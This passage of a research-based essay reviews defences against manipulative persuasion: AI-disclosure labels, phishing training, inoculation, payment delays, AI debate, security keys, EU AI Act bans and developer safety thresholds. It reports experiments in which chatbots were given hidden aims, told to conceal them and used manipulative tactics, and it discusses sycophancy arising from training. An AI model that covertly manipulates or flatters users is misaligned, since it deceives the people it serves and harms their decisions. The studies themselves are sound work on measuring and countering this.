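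Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to make sure users know when they are talking to an AI. Knowing this seems to do little to protect people from persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between the groups.

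In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a more informative warning on 1,500 British adults, who chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. Opinions moved by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent AI label. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim, and their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. The AI label alone gave people almost no new information, because at least 98 per cent of every group realised they were talking to an AI.

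The earlier experiments with hidden aims did not test an AI that was open about its aim. This one suggests that openness removes about half of the AI's effect on policy opinions. A plain statement of purpose might do less, because these participants also learned that the chatbot had been instructed to deceive them.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found a smaller benefit from warning people, in an experiment where 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". When a search engine placed these near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent when a chatbot actively promoted them. Adding a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced the chatbot's share only to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. However, people had little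 reason to resist, because the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. Those who had talked to the promoting chatbot were about as willing as the rest to keep their book instead of taking $1.

People's opinion of a persuader is a poor measure of whether a warning has worked. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI. But in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), ratings of a chatbot's persuasiveness fell after a disclosure without a matching drop in its effect on attitudes. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so the lower ratings may have had another cause.

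In their October 2026 study, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues warned people about a chatbot's manipulation as it happened. They had 488 Americans ask the chatbot for advice on everyday subjects. It had a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After its third reply, about half the participants got a notice that it could be manipulative. This group also saw tags on replies that used a manipulative tactic, and could click to see the phrase, the tactic and the motive behind it. Before and after the conversation, all participants rated a belief that the chatbot was promoting from 0 to 100. Those who got no warnings moved 15.3 points towards the belief, while those who got them moved 3.3 points.

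These warnings were accurate because they came from the chatbot's own plan, which a real manipulator would not share. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels barely agreed with those of human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. The study had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it is unclear whether the warnings helped people recognise bad advice or just made them disbelieve whatever the chatbot told them.

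### Training people to spot manipulation

Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of lesson or to an error page with no lesson.

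Across ten fake emails, an average of roughly 138 of every 1,000 untrained employees clicked. Training prevented about 17 of those clicks, a drop of 1.7 percentage points, but an attacker may need only one. The content of the email mattered far more than training. Fewer than 2 per cent of untrained staff fell for an email about an Outlook password, while 31 per cent fell for one about vacation policy.

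More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent. People who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Training may even backfire. An earlier company study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found that voluntary lessons of this kind did not help and may have made staff more susceptible. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 campaigns at an American university and estimated that clicking and then seeing the lesson made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click next time. They suspect people learn that clicking has no consequences. Some lessons did not have this effect, including those that urged staff to report suspicious emails.

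Psychological inoculation applies a similar idea to misinformation. It warns people about a misleading claim or tactic and shows them a weakened example, much as a vaccine uses a weakened germ. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 people, on how fast the protection fades. A text about climate misinformation had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. The effect of a game in which players spread fake news started at 0.78 and was no longer statistically significant after nine days. A video kept 78 per cent of its effect for 29 days in one experiment, though Maertens and colleagues also write that the video effects lost significance within two weeks. Reminders helped, mainly by refreshing people's memory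 of the lesson.

Inoculation might also make people distrust true claims. Suppose a reader sees 100 true and 100 false headlines, and rejects 70 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones. If a lesson leads her to reject 80 false headlines and still only 20 true ones, she has become better at telling them apart. If she instead rejects 80 false and 30 true ones, she has become more suspicious of headlines in general but no better at telling which are true.

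Researchers disagree about whether psychological inoculation helps people tell true information from false or just makes them more suspicious of everything. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments and found that games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. Two of its researchers also worked on the experiments about fading. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments and reached the opposite conclusion, but it also covered other methods, such as media literacy lessons, which may explain some of the disagreement. Paying people for accuracy did improve their discernment without making them more suspicious, which supports the view that people judge more carefully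 when they have something to gain or lose.

Judging headlines is in any case much easier than resisting a fraudster who has spent two months getting to know his victim.

### Time to think

Many countries let consumers cancel certain purchases. In the European Union, buyers generally have 14 days to cancel an online or doorstep purchase, and an American rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many doorstep purchases.

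A waiting period before a deal takes effect would help the man with present bias, who would have refused the lender's offer if he had needed to decide a month ahead. A right to cancel helps him less, because he already has the money and must make an effort to return it. In a survey by the law professor Jeff Sovern, American businesses that had to offer such a right reported that few customers used it.

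A delay helps less when someone holds a false belief. A man who thinks a fake trading account is genuine will probably still think so a few days later. In the AI persuasion experiments, more than a third of the effect on opinions lasted for a month, so a delay of a few days would not remove much of it. The main value of a delay is that a relative or a bank employee may hear about the payment in that time.

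Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. To measure how much fraud these delays prevent, researchers would have to delay a random half of suspicious payments and compare losses between the two halves. A fall in total national losses would not show that the delays worked, because in the same month banks became responsible for refunding most victims of this kind of fraud, which gave them a new reason to prevent it.

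Delays also affect honest customers. Suppose 100 of every million payments are fraudulent, and a bank's system holds 80 of them along with 0.1 per cent of the rest. Of the roughly 1,080 payments held, about 1,000 will be legitimate. Customers who have seen several false alarms may stop taking the bank's warnings seriously.

### A second opinion

The cases described earlier offer some evidence that second opinions protect people. Nobody in Milgram's experiment continued to the highest voltage when two experimenters disagreed, and Allan Brooks gave up his mathematical theory after consulting a second chatbot.

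An AI could also provide the opposing view. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two AI debaters that had the text argued for different answers. People chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. They also did better than when a single AI argued for an answer that might be wrong.

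The debaters in this experiment were easier to check than most advisers because a program confirmed which of their quotations were genuine. The people judging them also had no attachment to either side. A romance fraud victim, by contrast, trusts the fraudster far more than any other adviser and may never ask for a second opinion. The experiment did not test whether a rival AI could persuade such a person. A second chatbot is also less useful if it shares the first one's errors or has only the user's account.

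### Barriers to the act

Some protections work even if the persuader has fooled the victim. A physical security key, which a person plugs into a computer to log in, checks the website's address and will not respond to a fake one. Google began requiring its staff to use these keys in early 2017. The following year, it told the journalist Brian Krebs that nobody had successfully phished the work account of any of its more than 85,000 employees since. The address check explains this result better than any improvement in the employees' judgement would, although this was not a controlled trial.

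Payments are harder to protect because a bank can't verify that a recipient is honest. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone they reasonably believe is about to pay a fraudster, even if that person insists the payment is legitimate. The restrictions can last up to 30 days at a time. If the police are right, they override what the person wants now to protect what the person would want if they knew the facts. If the police are wrong, they have taken away a competent adult's control over their own money.

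Organisations can also require a second person to independently check and approve a dangerous act, such as a large transfer or a change to important software.

### Legal bans and company thresholds

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some uses of AI that involve subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

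The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can build up over time. The ban probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that persuaded someone to buy a sponsored e-book, because the loss is so small. It would cover one that deceived a pensioner into handing over his savings, but the operator would already be breaking fraud law. It is less clear whether the ban covers sycophancy. Under the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm, but a regulator would still have to decide whether flattery that emerged from training counts as "purposefully manipulative".

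AI developers also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that call for extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. The company said the addition built on its research into how AI systems manipulate people. Its experiments with Gemini are one way to measure such manipulation.

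In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The first version, published in December 2023, had tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy, and the company had rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. The revised framework concentrates on capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also has to be measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

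OpenAI's criteria suit a cyberattack better than a gradual change in what millions of people believe or whom they trust. Google DeepMind's work shows that persuasion is easy to measure in experiments, but no experiment has measured harm on the scale either company has in mind. The EU ban can apply when a system harms one person, but a model could help ruin many individual investors without reaching either company's threshold.

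### What caution costs

A person who ignored every persuader would be safe from manipulation, but would also miss good advice. The John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* describes work by the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and two colleagues, who argue that bias already leads people to reject truths more often than to accept falsehoods. Warnings can also reduce the influence of well-meant messages. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the chatbot's instructions disapproved more of the campaign behind it, which could be a problem for a health agency with an honest message.

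The quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy people would lose by ignoring a usually reliable adviser. Claude's true arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points and its false ones lowered it by 15.1. If these effects stayed the same for an adviser that argued for the right answer nine times out of ten, listening to it would raise accuracy by 0.9 × 12.2 − 0.1 × 15.1, or about 9.5 points. Listening would raise accuracy on average as long as the adviser was right more than about 55 per cent of the time.

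That calculation weights every mistake equally, but a single false answer could cost the listener her savings. She would do better to keep listening and require a delay, an independent check or another person's approval before doing anything she can't undo.
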